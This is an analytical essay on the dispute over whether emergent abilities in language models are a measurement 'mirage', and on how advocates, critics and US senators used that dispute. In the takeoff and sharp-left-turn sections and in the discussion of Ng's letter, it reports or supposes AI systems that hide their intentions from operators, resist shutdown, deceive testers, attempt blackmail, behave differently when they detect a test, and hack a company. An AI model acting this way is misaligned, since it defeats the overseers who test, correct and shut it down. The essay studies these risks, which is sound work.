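This argument doesn't depend on how quickly abilities appear. Its main premise, which Anthropic states in a memo summarizing the work of Ganguli and colleagues for policymakers, is that developers can't say precisely which new behaviors will come with a larger model. A month before the critique appeared, Ganguli told Quanta Magazine (2023) that researchers couldn't tell in which applications a capacity for harm would arise, "either smoothly or unpredictably".

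Steinhardt argued at greater length in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* against forecasting AI only by extending past trends. The essay lists four breaks with the past. Around 1995, cheap data storage made it practical for computers to learn from large collections of examples. Around 2015, cheap computing power did the same for neural networks with many layers. In 2020, GPT-3 learned new tasks from a few examples in its input. The last, in 2021, was "grokking", in which a network gets every training problem right after 1,000 steps but can't solve new problems of the same kind until around 100,000. Steinhardt concluded that trends would break more and more often, and that future systems would fail in strange ways that present ones don't. Steinhardt also acknowledged that the list probably suffers from selection bias and that experimental findings often hold up surprisingly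 well as systems grow.

Steinhardt counted all four as phase transitions, but storage became cheap gradually. A gigabyte cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and still cost about $9,000 in 1990. The surprise was what people could do with cheap storage, such as statistical machine translation. That idea dated from 1949, and IBM published its first working model in 1988. This example never depended on a test score, so a change of metric cannot explain it away.

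The mirage critique weakens the argument only for abilities that somebody has already named and knows how to measure in parts. Even for those abilities, progress on prediction has been limited. Two years after the critique, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo returned to the problem with a larger group. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect of scale on loss as well established but the prediction of specific abilities as still out of reach, and identifies one cause of the difficulty. The three researchers had thus accepted much of the premise that worried Ganguli and Steinhardt.

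### The argument from hidden abilities

1. A model accepts any input, and tests can cover only a tiny share of the possible ones.
2. An input that nobody has tested may bring out a harmful ability.
3. Developers rely on tests when they decide whether a model is safe to release.
4. Therefore, they may release a model with a harmful ability that they don't know about.

Ganguli and colleagues illustrated this with *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. Players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic, so a product that seemed to have one narrow purpose gave them access to nearly all of GPT-3's abilities.

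"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" also reports an experiment in which researchers asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a use the researchers consider wrong. The dataset covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. A court official could misuse a general-purpose model this way just by typing in the question, without anyone building a special system.

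A model's abilities can also change after its tests. CSET gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which can make a model much better at math without further training. Failing to find a harmful prompt doesn't prove that none exists, since a computer program may find prompts that human testers missed. Rules of thumb about model size also go out of date. Wei and colleagues recall that training models to follow written instructions at first seemed to work only at 68 billion parameters or more. Another team then got similar behavior from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design, which a regulator would have missed by testing only the larger models.

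The critique does not affect this argument, and one of its findings supports it. The small GPT-3 models had a slight skill at arithmetic that only a longer test revealed, which is a harmless example of a hidden ability.

### The argument from fast steady progress

1. AI improves along fairly smooth trends.
2. If those trends continue for a few more years, AI will reach harmful levels of ability.
3. Laws, institutions and technical defenses take longer than that to adapt.
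4. Therefore, people may see the danger coming and still not be ready for it.

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), described a future like this in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". He expected what the field calls a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year. At 3 percent a year, an economy takes about 23 years to double.

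The researcher Tom Davidson later built a model of such a takeoff. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the model predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. The review compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, whose face is gradual and continuous at every point.

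The critique doesn't weaken this argument, and may strengthen it. If abilities improve smoothly under a suitable metric, as Schaeffer and colleagues hold, it is more reasonable to extend the trend. That would weaken a common objection, that smooth trends in loss reveal little about what models will be able to do. AI Snake Oil, a newsletter skeptical of many claims about AI, argues that scaling laws describe only how well models predict the next word, and that new abilities follow no such law. If so, nobody can count on the next model being dangerous, or even useful.

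Smooth trends can also speed up progress. Ganguli and colleagues argued that companies invest in large models because scaling laws make the return less uncertain. Some harms also grow with model size. Wei and colleagues cite findings that larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat common human falsehoods, and that larger models memorized more of their training data, which is a problem if that data contains private information.

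### The takeoff debate

Christiano was writing against people who expected a much more abrupt change. Their dispute is far older than the research on emergent abilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces it to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay in September 2021. His organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the exchange that November (MIRI 2021), seven months before Wei and colleagues released their paper.

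Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how suddenly AI would gain power over the world, not about test scores. Yudkowsky thought the economy might keep growing at about 5 percent a year until the moment an AI killed everyone. His main example of a small difference with a large effect was human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as humans, but they haven't developed even a small part of a space program. He also used the example of a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the one before, but keeps growing if it is 1.001 times the size.

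Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting apes for their ability to build a civilization, so that ability could rise suddenly as a side effect. AI developers do aim at usefulness, so usefulness should rise more steadily. This resembles the mirage critique, since in both cases whether progress looks sudden depends on what is being measured. But if side effects change quickly, an ability that no developer is aiming for, such as deceiving a tester, might still appear abruptly.

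Yudkowsky never denied that there would be smooth curves. According to the transcript, "there is always some step of the process that you can point to" that is continuous. One example was an AI that gets steadily better at hiding its intentions. While it can hide only 95 percent of them, it has good reason to behave, because its operators might catch it. Once it can hide all of them, that reason is gone, so its behavior changes suddenly even though its skill improved gradually. In the later discussion, Yudkowsky also shared a commenter's complaint that nobody could tell from a loss curve when a model would be able to hack computers.

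Yudkowsky's position already allowed for a sudden change while the underlying measures moved smoothly, so the mirage critique couldn't refute it. But the position is hard to test if it fits every smooth curve, and Christiano complained that Yudkowsky wouldn't predict anything measurable before the end of the world.

Other objections to a fast takeoff had nothing to do with metrics either. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argued against the idea that AI systems could improve themselves until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, because it requires implausible assumptions about growth.

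### The "sharp left turn"

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI predicts that some AI system will eventually become good at fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this the sharp left turn, and fears that the system's good behavior won't carry over to these fields along with its abilities.

The argument again relies on evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, and for a long time hunger and sexual desire served that end well enough. When humans became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. Soares imagines a company that decides alignment was easy because it has trained an AI to accept being shut down and to answer moral questions correctly. In his scenario, the AI becomes more capable after the left turn and resists being shut down.

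Suddenness matters here because a slow turn would give researchers more time to notice that the system's good behavior was failing and to fix it. But the essay's argument for the turn isn't based on benchmark jumps, so the critique doesn't undermine its main premise. A commenter on the post raised a more relevant objection, that AI development will differ from evolution in some ways and any solution to alignment will exploit at least one of those differences, so the analogy alone can't show that a particular solution will fail. A later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, sets out the opposite view, that alignment carries over further than ability does. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

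Soares named some things that would count against the theory, including a better technical understanding of intelligence and AI systems that pass certain levels of ability without a left turn. But he also conceded that most of the advance evidence was already available, so current skeptics would probably remain skeptical until it was too late.

People soon confused the two ideas. *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article about the critique from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says that emergent properties are "sometimes called 'sharp left turns'" because of the shape of the graphs. Anyone who believed this would think the critique had refuted Soares. Schaeffer and colleagues may have encouraged the confusion by citing two posts about the sharp left turn to explain why emergent abilities matter for safety.

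### Should the critique lower concern?

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work, might still have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

This view has good arguments behind it. The jumps were the main systematic evidence that language models could gain abilities without warning, and without that evidence it's reasonable to expect gradual improvement, as with most technologies. The critique also suggests a practical remedy, which is to run more attempts. If the regulator in the example ran 1,000 instead of 20, it could expect about one completed attack from the month-6 model and 28 from the month-12 model. It would see the rate rising without knowing anything about the ten steps. Such a test might be affordable for hacking, where a computer can often check whether an attack worked.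 Someone who feared AI mainly because of those graphs should therefore fear it less and trust testing more.

The case against is that an attack can do no harm unless every step succeeds. A bank loses nothing if an attacker completes only nine of the ten steps, so the score that matters to the victim is all-or-nothing, and it still jumps. A longer test also helps only if someone has thought of the attack, has the resources to run it 1,000 times, and can finish preparing in the time that remains. Running 1,000 full trials of a biological weapon is not feasible.

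Both cases are sound but limited, and they differ mainly over whether people will find and watch the right measure before a dangerous model arrives. The critique offered no evidence that anyone would find such a measure in time for weapons design or deception, and general intelligence isn't even a single task with a known scoring rule. Schaeffer's remark therefore goes well beyond what the paper showed. The critique justifies a limited drop in concern, mostly among people who relied on the argument from sudden jumps.

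## How did safety advocates and their critics use the dispute?

In the months before the mirage critique appeared, an open letter and a public talk warned about emergent abilities in AI. Soon after the critique came out, a policy paper had to respond to it, and in 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Ng used it to argue that people would see any danger coming. By 2026 several leading advocates were basing their warnings on fast progress instead of sudden jumps in ability. But one of the speakers from the 2023 talk was still telling the story of a model that suddenly learned to answer questions in Persian.

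### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 31,000 people have signed it. It uses the word "emergent" once, in a phrase about "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities."

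The letter doesn't explain the phrase, and its list of research on AI risk doesn't include Wei and colleagues' paper. A reader could take "emergent" to mean that abilities appear suddenly, that nobody foresaw them, or only that nobody programmed them. The letter is clearer in saying that even the creators of these systems can't "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. That problem would be just as serious if every ability grew gradually.

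Nine days later the institute defended the letter in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which don't mention emergence. They argue that AI can already compete with people at many tasks, that it keeps getting more powerful, and that nobody knows the upper limit. One example is a drug-discovery model that researchers used in 2022 to design chemical weapons. This ability wasn't emergent, since the researchers had deliberately set up a specialized system to produce toxic molecules. The FAQs also describe the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, which assumes that ability rises fairly regularly with scale.

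The FAQs first came out about a month before the critique, so the critique probably doesn't explain why they leave out emergence, though the institute has kept the page open to updates and some of the wording may be later. It seems more likely that the institute never thought of sudden jumps as the main reason for a pause. Some readers did, however, and Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* summarized the whole letter as a warning about "risks to humanity caused by emergent behaviours".

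### "The A.I. Dilemma"

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, made much more use of sudden jumps in ability. In their talk "The A.I. Dilemma", given shortly before the launch of GPT-4, Raskin described a graph of models from OpenAI and Google that differed only in size. His description closely matches the arithmetic graph from Wei and colleagues. Raskin said that as the models grow, they can't do arithmetic, "and at some point, boom", they can. The next example was a model that had learned to answer questions in English and, at a larger size, could suddenly answer them in Persian. Raskin added that "no one knows why."

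Harris contrasted language models with electricity. Sending more current through a system doesn't give it a new kind of intelligence, but making a language model bigger apparently does.

The mirage critique applies directly to the arithmetic example, since small GPT-3 models could already do some arithmetic. It also gives a reason to doubt the Persian example, because a graph of final scores doesn't show whether the smaller models were getting closer to the right answers.

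Most of the other evidence in the talk didn't involve jumps. Raskin said that GPT models had no theory of mind (the ability to work out what someone else is thinking) in 2018, that of a four-year-old in 2020, that of a seven-year-old by January 2022, and almost that of a nine-year-old by November 2022. If these figures are right, the ability improved quickly but fairly steadily. Raskin was alarmed that researchers had noticed it only a month before the talk, when some of the models had been available for about two years. This was a hidden ability, and changing the metric wouldn't have revealed it sooner, because nobody had been running the test. The talk didn't discuss whether a test designed for children measures the same thing in a language model.

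Harris also said that ChatGPT had turned out to have "research-grade chemistry" knowledge, and that its makers had therefore given more than 100 million people the ability to make nerve gas from materials sold at Home Depot. This claim was much too strong, and Harris didn't describe any trial in which an ordinary person had tried it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes similar research more carefully. In that experiment, researchers connected a language model to the internet, a program for running code, equipment manuals and a remotely controlled laboratory. The system was sometimes willing to plan and carry out workable methods for making illegal drugs and chemical weapons. Ordinary ChatGPT users don't have this equipment. The paper also says that the models then in use did not yet appear to have abilities that could severely threaten public safety.

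The talk's best evidence about speed came from a 2021 forecasting contest with $30,000 in prizes. The forecasters expected AI to score 52 percent on a set of competition math problems after four years, but it passed 50 percent in less than one. They knew which test they were forecasting and how it would be scored, so they had underestimated the pace of progress rather than overlooked the ability.

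If Harris and Raskin had cut the arithmetic and Persian examples, they would have lost the most memorable part of their explanation of emergence. They could still have argued that progress was fast and that companies were releasing models without knowing everything the models could do.

### How "Frontier AI Regulation" answered the critique

"Frontier AI Regulation" came out in July 2023, less than three months after the critique, and a revised version followed in November. Its 24 authors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several policy institutes, though not all endorsed every claim. The paper proposed that governments set safety standards for frontier models, require developers to report what they were training, and perhaps license the most capable models.

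They based this on three problems. The first is that frontier models can be hard to control once people are using them, and the second is that the models can spread quickly through open release, copying or theft. The third, which they called the "unexpected capabilities problem", is that dangerous abilities "can arise unpredictably and undetected". Sudden jumps in ability are only part of the evidence for this third problem.

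The November version says that overall performance improves smoothly but specific abilities can improve "quite suddenly". It reprints Wei and colleagues' graph and says that, though this is "debated", researchers have repeatedly seen sudden improvement in abilities as varied as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. A footnote to the graph refers readers to Schaeffer and colleagues, but the discussion of their argument is in Appendix B, almost thirty pages later.

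The four references for the sentence about repeated observations provide less independent support than a reader might expect, because Jason Wei wrote or co-wrote three of them. These are Wei and colleagues' paper and two posts on his website, a list of 137 emergent abilities and the reply to critics. The fourth is Samuel Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023).

Appendix B describes the critique fairly, then gives two reasons why the critique does not "comprehensively" disprove emergent abilities. Wei had already given both reasons.

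The first argument is that all-or-nothing results are often what people care about. A math answer is right or wrong, and what matters about a self-driving car is how often it crashes. The math example supports this argument, but the car example partly undermines it, because even an all-or-nothing result gives a gradual measure when there are enough trials. A company whose cars drive millions of miles could watch the crash rate fall from one per 10,000 miles to one per 100,000, well before the cars were safe enough to sell.

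Appendix B doesn't discuss using a longer test this way, although Schaeffer and colleagues had done so. A regulator who does the same doesn't have to decide what counts as a nearly correct answer.

The second and stronger reason is that researchers often don't know beforehand which measure to use, even if some gradual measure would predict success. Suppose a model has to multiply 6 by 7. One version answers 43, which is off by one. Another answers 13, the result of adding the numbers instead of multiplying them. A researcher who measures numerical distance will prefer the first version, while one who looks for a single mistaken operation may prefer the second. They could draw different curves from the same answers and make different forecasts. As Anderljung and colleagues put it, forecasters would have to make a "subjective choice between many possible alternatives".

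The case for regulation in "Frontier AI Regulation" depends only on the claim that developers might fail to foresee or notice a dangerous ability. The second reason supports that claim well, but neither reason proves the stronger claim that something changes suddenly inside a model.

### Would the policy proposals survive without jumps?

The unexpected capabilities problem would remain even if nobody had ever published a graph with a jump in it. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model can do so many things that nobody could test them all. They also list five ways to get more out of a finished model:

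- training it further on material from one field
- asking it to reason step by step
- giving it tools such as a search engine
- using another program to find better prompts
- building it into a larger piece of software

They compare a model that uses tools to a carpenter, whose abilities depend on the equipment at hand. A developer could test a model thoroughly and still be surprised by what it can do after a customer connects it to a new tool.

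Some surprising behavior in a model is discovered only years after its release. Long after OpenAI released GPT-3, for example, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in February 2023 that a company has to release a model to a million people before it discovers some of the things the model can do. Anderljung and colleagues quoted this in support of their argument. Amodei's point applies whether those abilities appeared suddenly or gradually during the model's development.

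One option Anderljung and colleagues suggested was to regulate any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, roughly 300 times the computing power used to train GPT-3. At 2023 prices, the computing alone would have cost about $100 million or more. This rule depends on regular progress, since it makes sense only if models trained with more computing power tend to have more abilities, including dangerous ones. Anderljung and colleagues thought the evidence supported this assumption, but warned that better algorithms would let developers get the same abilities from less computing, so they suggested lowering the threshold over time.

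Using a regular trend to choose which models to test is consistent with saying that nobody knows what the tests will find. Life insurers similarly charge older customers more without knowing who will die that year.

One proposal does depend on how people measure jumps. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers of frontier models might have to avoid "large jumps in capabilities between model generations". Two regulators who used different measures could disagree about whether a developer had broken that rule. In the earlier example of a ten-step cyberattack, reliability at each step rose from 0.7 to 0.9 between two models, while the chance of completing the attack rose from 2.8 to 35 percent. A regulator who measured reliability at each step might allow the new model, but one who measured completion probably wouldn't. The completion rate is the better measure for a rule meant to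 prevent attacks, since it determines how much damage an attacker can do.

Anderljung and colleagues also quoted Steinhardt's observation that progress on benchmarks "happened significantly faster than forecasters expected". This supports an argument for regulation based on fast, steady progress. It is better evidence than the disputed graph because the forecasters made their predictions beforehand.

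### What happened to the jump claim by 2026?

Harris was still using the Persian example in an April 2026 interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), and called it a "famous example". Harris described a model trained on the internet that is answering questions in English when "suddenly it learns how to answer questions in Farsi", and added that "no one taught it that language". In 2023 Raskin had explained that the model's training text contained many languages, so the surprising thing was that it could answer questions in Persian, not that it had encountered Persian at all. Harris left out that explanation, which makes the 2026 version sound more mysterious, and didn't mention that anyone had disputed the evidence for such jumps.

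Harris sometimes uses the language of jumps for the difference between one product and the next. In another interview that month, also transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Harris recalled that people inside AI companies had called in January 2023 to warn of "a huge step function in AI capabilities". They meant GPT-4, which could pass the bar exam. The public may well see a big step between two products even if the technology has improved steadily, because companies don't release every intermediate model. Such a step can still catch people unprepared, but it isn't evidence that any ability appears suddenly at a certain model size.

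The Future of Life Institute moved to a different argument, about the danger of a certain level of ability, which would apply whether AI reached that level in one jump or after ten years of visible progress. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, with more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it.

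In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) presents the regularity of AI progress as a reason for concern. He argues that AI gets "predictably better" at nearly every mental skill that researchers can measure, and that if this "smooth, unyielding increase" in ability continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. One of his examples of this smooth trend starts with AI struggling with elementary school arithmetic three years earlier, although arithmetic had been the standard example of a sudden jump in 2022.

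Amodei's claim is too broad, because the scaling laws predict average loss much better than they predict particular skills. In published notes on the essay, Glenn Lockwood more carefully describes scaling as "jagged at the micro level but smooth at the macro level". His description fits the evidence better and allows for unpleasant surprises in individual abilities.

For Amodei, the main thing nobody can predict is how a model will behave. The essay lists obsessions, flattery, laziness, deception, blackmail and cheating as behaviors that have already appeared, mostly without anyone intending them. It also describes a different kind of threshold, the point at which AI becomes more powerful than people. Amodei expects hidden problems from training to be especially likely to appear then, because AI will have many more possible actions, including ways to deceive people. A model could approach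 that point gradually and still start to act differently once it got there. Changing a benchmark's metric doesn't weaken this argument. But the argument can't be tested the way the arithmetic jumps could, because nobody has yet measured how models behave past that point.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". As Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow down AI development if that ever became necessary. Unlike the 2023 pause letter, it did not call for an immediate stop or slowdown.

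*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the full open letter, which never mentions emergent abilities. The signers wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that "it is hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress". They feared that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, whose scaling laws had helped persuade people that progress was regular. By one count on the day of publication, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed.

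Sudden change could also come from AI speeding up AI research, and this argument doesn't rely on any test score. Suppose that each new generation of AI improves on the last by the same amount, but that AI's help with research makes each generation take 20 percent less time than the one before. If the first generation takes 12 months, the next takes 9.6, and the one after that takes 7.7. The first five generations take about 40 months, but the next five take only 13. Although the improvement per generation stays the same, a regulator who needed a year to respond would soon be several generations behind.

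The result depends on research not getting harder. In this example, AI's help makes researchers 25 percent faster with each generation. If each generation also takes 25 percent more work than the last, the two effects cancel and ten generations take ten years. Thorstad's objection about implausible growth assumptions applies here too. The mirage critique doesn't help either side, because it concerns how a model's score changes with its size, not the speed of research.

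Nate Soares, who had predicted the "sharp left turn" in 2022, called the letter's sentences on accelerating research "Solid!" but thought the letter as a whole was too mild. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares doubted that security measures would help once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

The main changes in wording were these:

| Who | Around 2023 | Later | What happened to the jump claim |
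|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and Raskin | Arithmetic and Persian appear with a "boom" | Harris says a model "suddenly" learned to answer in Farsi (2026) | Kept |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Abilities can improve "quite suddenly", "though debated" | No later version after November 2023 | Hedged |
| Future of Life Institute | "Emergent capabilities" | Ban superintelligence until it is safe (2025) | Dropped |
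| Amodei | Some abilities come to light only after release | Ability rises smoothly, but behavior is unpredictable (2026) | Never used in the 2023 remark; the 2026 essay relies on smooth progress |
| Signers of "Pacing the Frontier" | No joint statement | Automated research could speed up progress beyond control (2026) | Absent |

There is little evidence that the critique persuaded advocates to give up the claim. Only "Frontier AI Regulation" clearly changed how it presented the jumps because of the critique, and it kept the graph. The other advocates had plenty of reasons to talk about something else. By July 2026 they could point to real incidents, such as an unreleased OpenAI model that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face shortly before the letter came out. A warning based on such an incident is easier for the public to understand than one based on a graph of three-digit addition,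 and much harder to dismiss as a product of the scoring.

### Andrew Ng's case for "plenty of time"

Critics of AI doom used the dispute too. The clearest example is Andrew Ng's (2024) *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a letter in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI. It opens with a game of hide-and-seek in which Ng's five-year-old daughter planned to hide in the closet and told her three-year-old brother to say she was in the bathroom, but whispered so loudly that Ng heard the whole plan. Ng thinks AI's ability to deceive people will also develop slowly, with obvious mistakes at first.

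Ng then summarizes the mirage critique in the letter, comparing exact match to a combination lock that opens only if all ten digits are right. He adds that people who had followed earlier language models saw GPT-3 as one more step in steady progress, and that years of gradual improvement led up to AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. He concludes that AI's harmful uses should also grow gradually, and is confident that "we will have plenty of time to spot issues in advance".

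This goes beyond the critique, which did not show that every ability develops gradually. Ng may still be right about deception, but the combination lock example doesn't prove it.

Gradual progress can also be fast. The lock example shows how a curve can be smooth when plotted against a model's accuracy, but not how many months the improvement will take. AlphaGo is an awkward example for the same reason. Ng says its victory surprised the public even though specialists could see years of progress behind it. If a dangerous ability emerged the same way, specialists might have plenty of warning while hospitals, banks and governments had very little.

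Deception creates another difficulty because it becomes harder to measure as models get better at it. Suppose three successive models each try to deceive their testers 100 times, and the testers catch 90 of the first model's attempts, 50 of the second's and 10 of the third's. The models have become better at deception, but the testers have recorded fewer lies. Unless the testers can count the attempts independently, they might conclude that the models were becoming more honest. Ng noticed the hide-and-seek plot only because the children were bad at it.

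Experience since then partly supports Ng. Amodei reports that researchers caught Claude models deceiving people and attempting blackmail in laboratory tests, before such behavior had caused a disaster. But he also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested. When researchers altered a test model internally so that it treated the situation as real, it behaved worse. Researchers did get the early warning that Ng expected, but they also found signs that tests might become less reliable.

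Ng's argument depends on abilities developing regularly enough for people to see harmful ones coming. Other skeptics rely on nearly the opposite premise. The newsletter AI Snake Oil, for example, questions whether abilities are regular enough to extrapolate in that way. Either argument can be used against a confident prediction of disaster, but someone who applies both to the same ability will have trouble explaining why we should expect a long warning.

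Ng's conclusion that there will be plenty of time also depends on people continuing to monitor what models can do and to perform "red-teaming exercises", in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Anderljung and colleagues recommended much the same thing, but wanted outside experts to take part and governments to make sure it happened. In the letter, Ng doesn't say who should do the testing or what should happen if a company skips it.

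## What was the US Congress told?

In July 2023, three months after Schaeffer and colleagues published their mirage critique, three prominent experts testified to the US Senate about the dangers of AI. They warned about rapid progress, surprises and inadequate tests, but none of them mentioned emergent abilities. They were more careful than Senator Chris Murphy, who had posted online that March that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry. That December, members of a House committee raised the dispute over sudden jumps in a letter about research funding. They used the critique to dismiss a paper whose claims Schaeffer and colleagues had not tested.

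### The first hearing, May 2023

A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee opened a series of hearings on AI on 16 May 2023. According to the transcript, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), Senator Richard Durbin asked whether AI was "a quantitative change in technology or a qualitative change". Experts had suggested to him that it was qualitative.

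Steinhardt had defined emergence in almost the same terms, but Durbin wanted to know whether Congress should treat AI differently from earlier inventions. He mentioned how different today's phones look from those in *Seinfeld*, a television comedy that began in 1989. Phones improved gradually over those decades, so a technology can change daily life a great deal without a sudden jump in what it can do.

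Senator Josh Hawley said the hearing couldn't have happened a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". GPT-3 had been available since 2020, so public attention had changed more abruptly than the models had.

None of the three witnesses mentioned emergent abilities in their opening statements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the government might license and test models "above a threshold of capabilities". He said OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it.

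Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, gave an example of what such tests can miss. A month after GPT-4's release, OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT. Other developers soon built Auto-GPT, which could access the internet directly and write computer code. Marcus warned that the security consequences could be drastic and hard to predict. This is the argument from hidden abilities, since people had found new uses for a finished model after OpenAI had tested it. But Amodei told the same subcommittee in July 2023 that systems like Auto-GPT were not yet very effective, though he worried about where they were heading.

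Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. This approach works best when lawmakers can list the dangerous uses beforehand, and people who argue that AI may develop unforeseen abilities doubt that they can.

### Amodei's "straightforward extrapolation"

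At the second hearing, on 25 July, Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, told senators that the most important thing to understand about AI was how fast it was moving. He called its progress "predictable" and said a system's power could be measured roughly by multiplying three things:

- the number of chips used to train it, which was growing two- to fivefold each year
- the speed of those chips, which was doubling every one to two years
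- the efficiency of the training algorithms, which was roughly doubling each year

Together these figures imply that AI's power was growing about 6- to 20-fold a year. It would therefore grow 32-fold in two years at the slower rate, or 8,000-fold in three years at the faster one. Even if all three trends continued, a senator planning for Amodei's "2-3 years" would have faced a very wide range of possibilities.

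Amodei also said that two years earlier, people had thought it absurd that an AI system could tell a good joke, but chatbots now did it often. He treated this as an ordinary product of what he called "smooth, rapid improvement", a trend he had helped to document at OpenAI. Someone who believed in sudden jumps could have called it an emergent ability instead.

Amodei's main warning was about biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether language models could supply knowledge that would-be attackers can't get from Google or textbooks. The models could fill in some of the difficult steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He said "a straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years, unless developers added safeguards.

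Amodei was arguing from fast, steady progress, and the mirage critique doesn't weaken that argument, but the evidence he gave was weak. He described the study only in general terms and offered senators a private briefing on the details, so his public testimony contained no series of scores to extrapolate from. Rapid growth in chips and algorithms makes better models likely, but it doesn't show when a model will be able to help with a particular step in making a weapon.

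Like the argument from sudden jumps, the extrapolation implies that an assistant could become dangerous quickly. If an attacker needs help with every missing step, steady improvement could turn a nearly useless assistant into a dangerous one within a model generation or two, as in the ten-step cyberattack discussed earlier.

In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that a model's average loss is very predictable, but that the point at which a particular ability will appear is "much less predictable". He left this distinction out of his testimony, and without it senators could easily have assumed that Anthropic had a curve showing when the biological danger would arrive. He did express some uncertainty about the date. Near the end of the hearing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), he told senators to aim for 2025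 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

Amodei was much less confident about predicting how models would behave. He testified that it was hard to find all of a system's bad behaviors without first releasing it widely, which is the dangerous step. This is again the argument from hidden abilities. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he similarly called the models "very unpredictable" and said companies grow them more than they build them.

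Amodei therefore wanted developers to test models regularly during training and before release. Frequent tests during training could give some warning of even a steep rise in an ability, if the testers knew what to look for. He expected that some tests would wrongly clear a dangerous model, so he also supported a way to recall models after release. He compared regulators to people trying to judge whether an airplane was safe a few years after the invention of flight.

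Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, repeated Amodei's three factors in his opening remarks and called AI's development "inexorable". He later told the witnesses he thought they all agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", but they had been more cautious. Amodei thought truly autonomous AI would take longer than the two to three years he gave for the biological risk, and Yoshua Bengio said it could take a couple of decades.

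### Bengio's surprise

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for work on neural networks. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he said that AI had improved steadily for two decades, "often in surprising ways". The methods behind ChatGPT weren't revolutionary, he wrote, but combining them with huge amounts of data and computing power had produced gains that he and many others had not expected. He had once thought that human-level AI was between a few decades and a century away, but now thought it was between a few years and a couple of decades away.

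At the hearing he described the arrival of systems like ChatGPT as a "giant leap", giving the example that people now found it hard to tell whether they were talking with a person or a machine. This sounds like the argument from sudden jumps, but gradual improvement could have the same effect, because passing for human is close to an all-or-nothing test. A chatbot's conversation could improve steadily for years while people still noticed its mistakes, and then a modest further improvement could fool them.

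The mirage critique may explain this leap, but Bengio's surprise is still just as important, because he knew the field as well as almost anyone and misjudged what more data and computing power would do. His testimony therefore supports the argument from unforeseen abilities, but it is only moderately strong evidence because he was describing a change of mind, not comparing a written forecast with the results.

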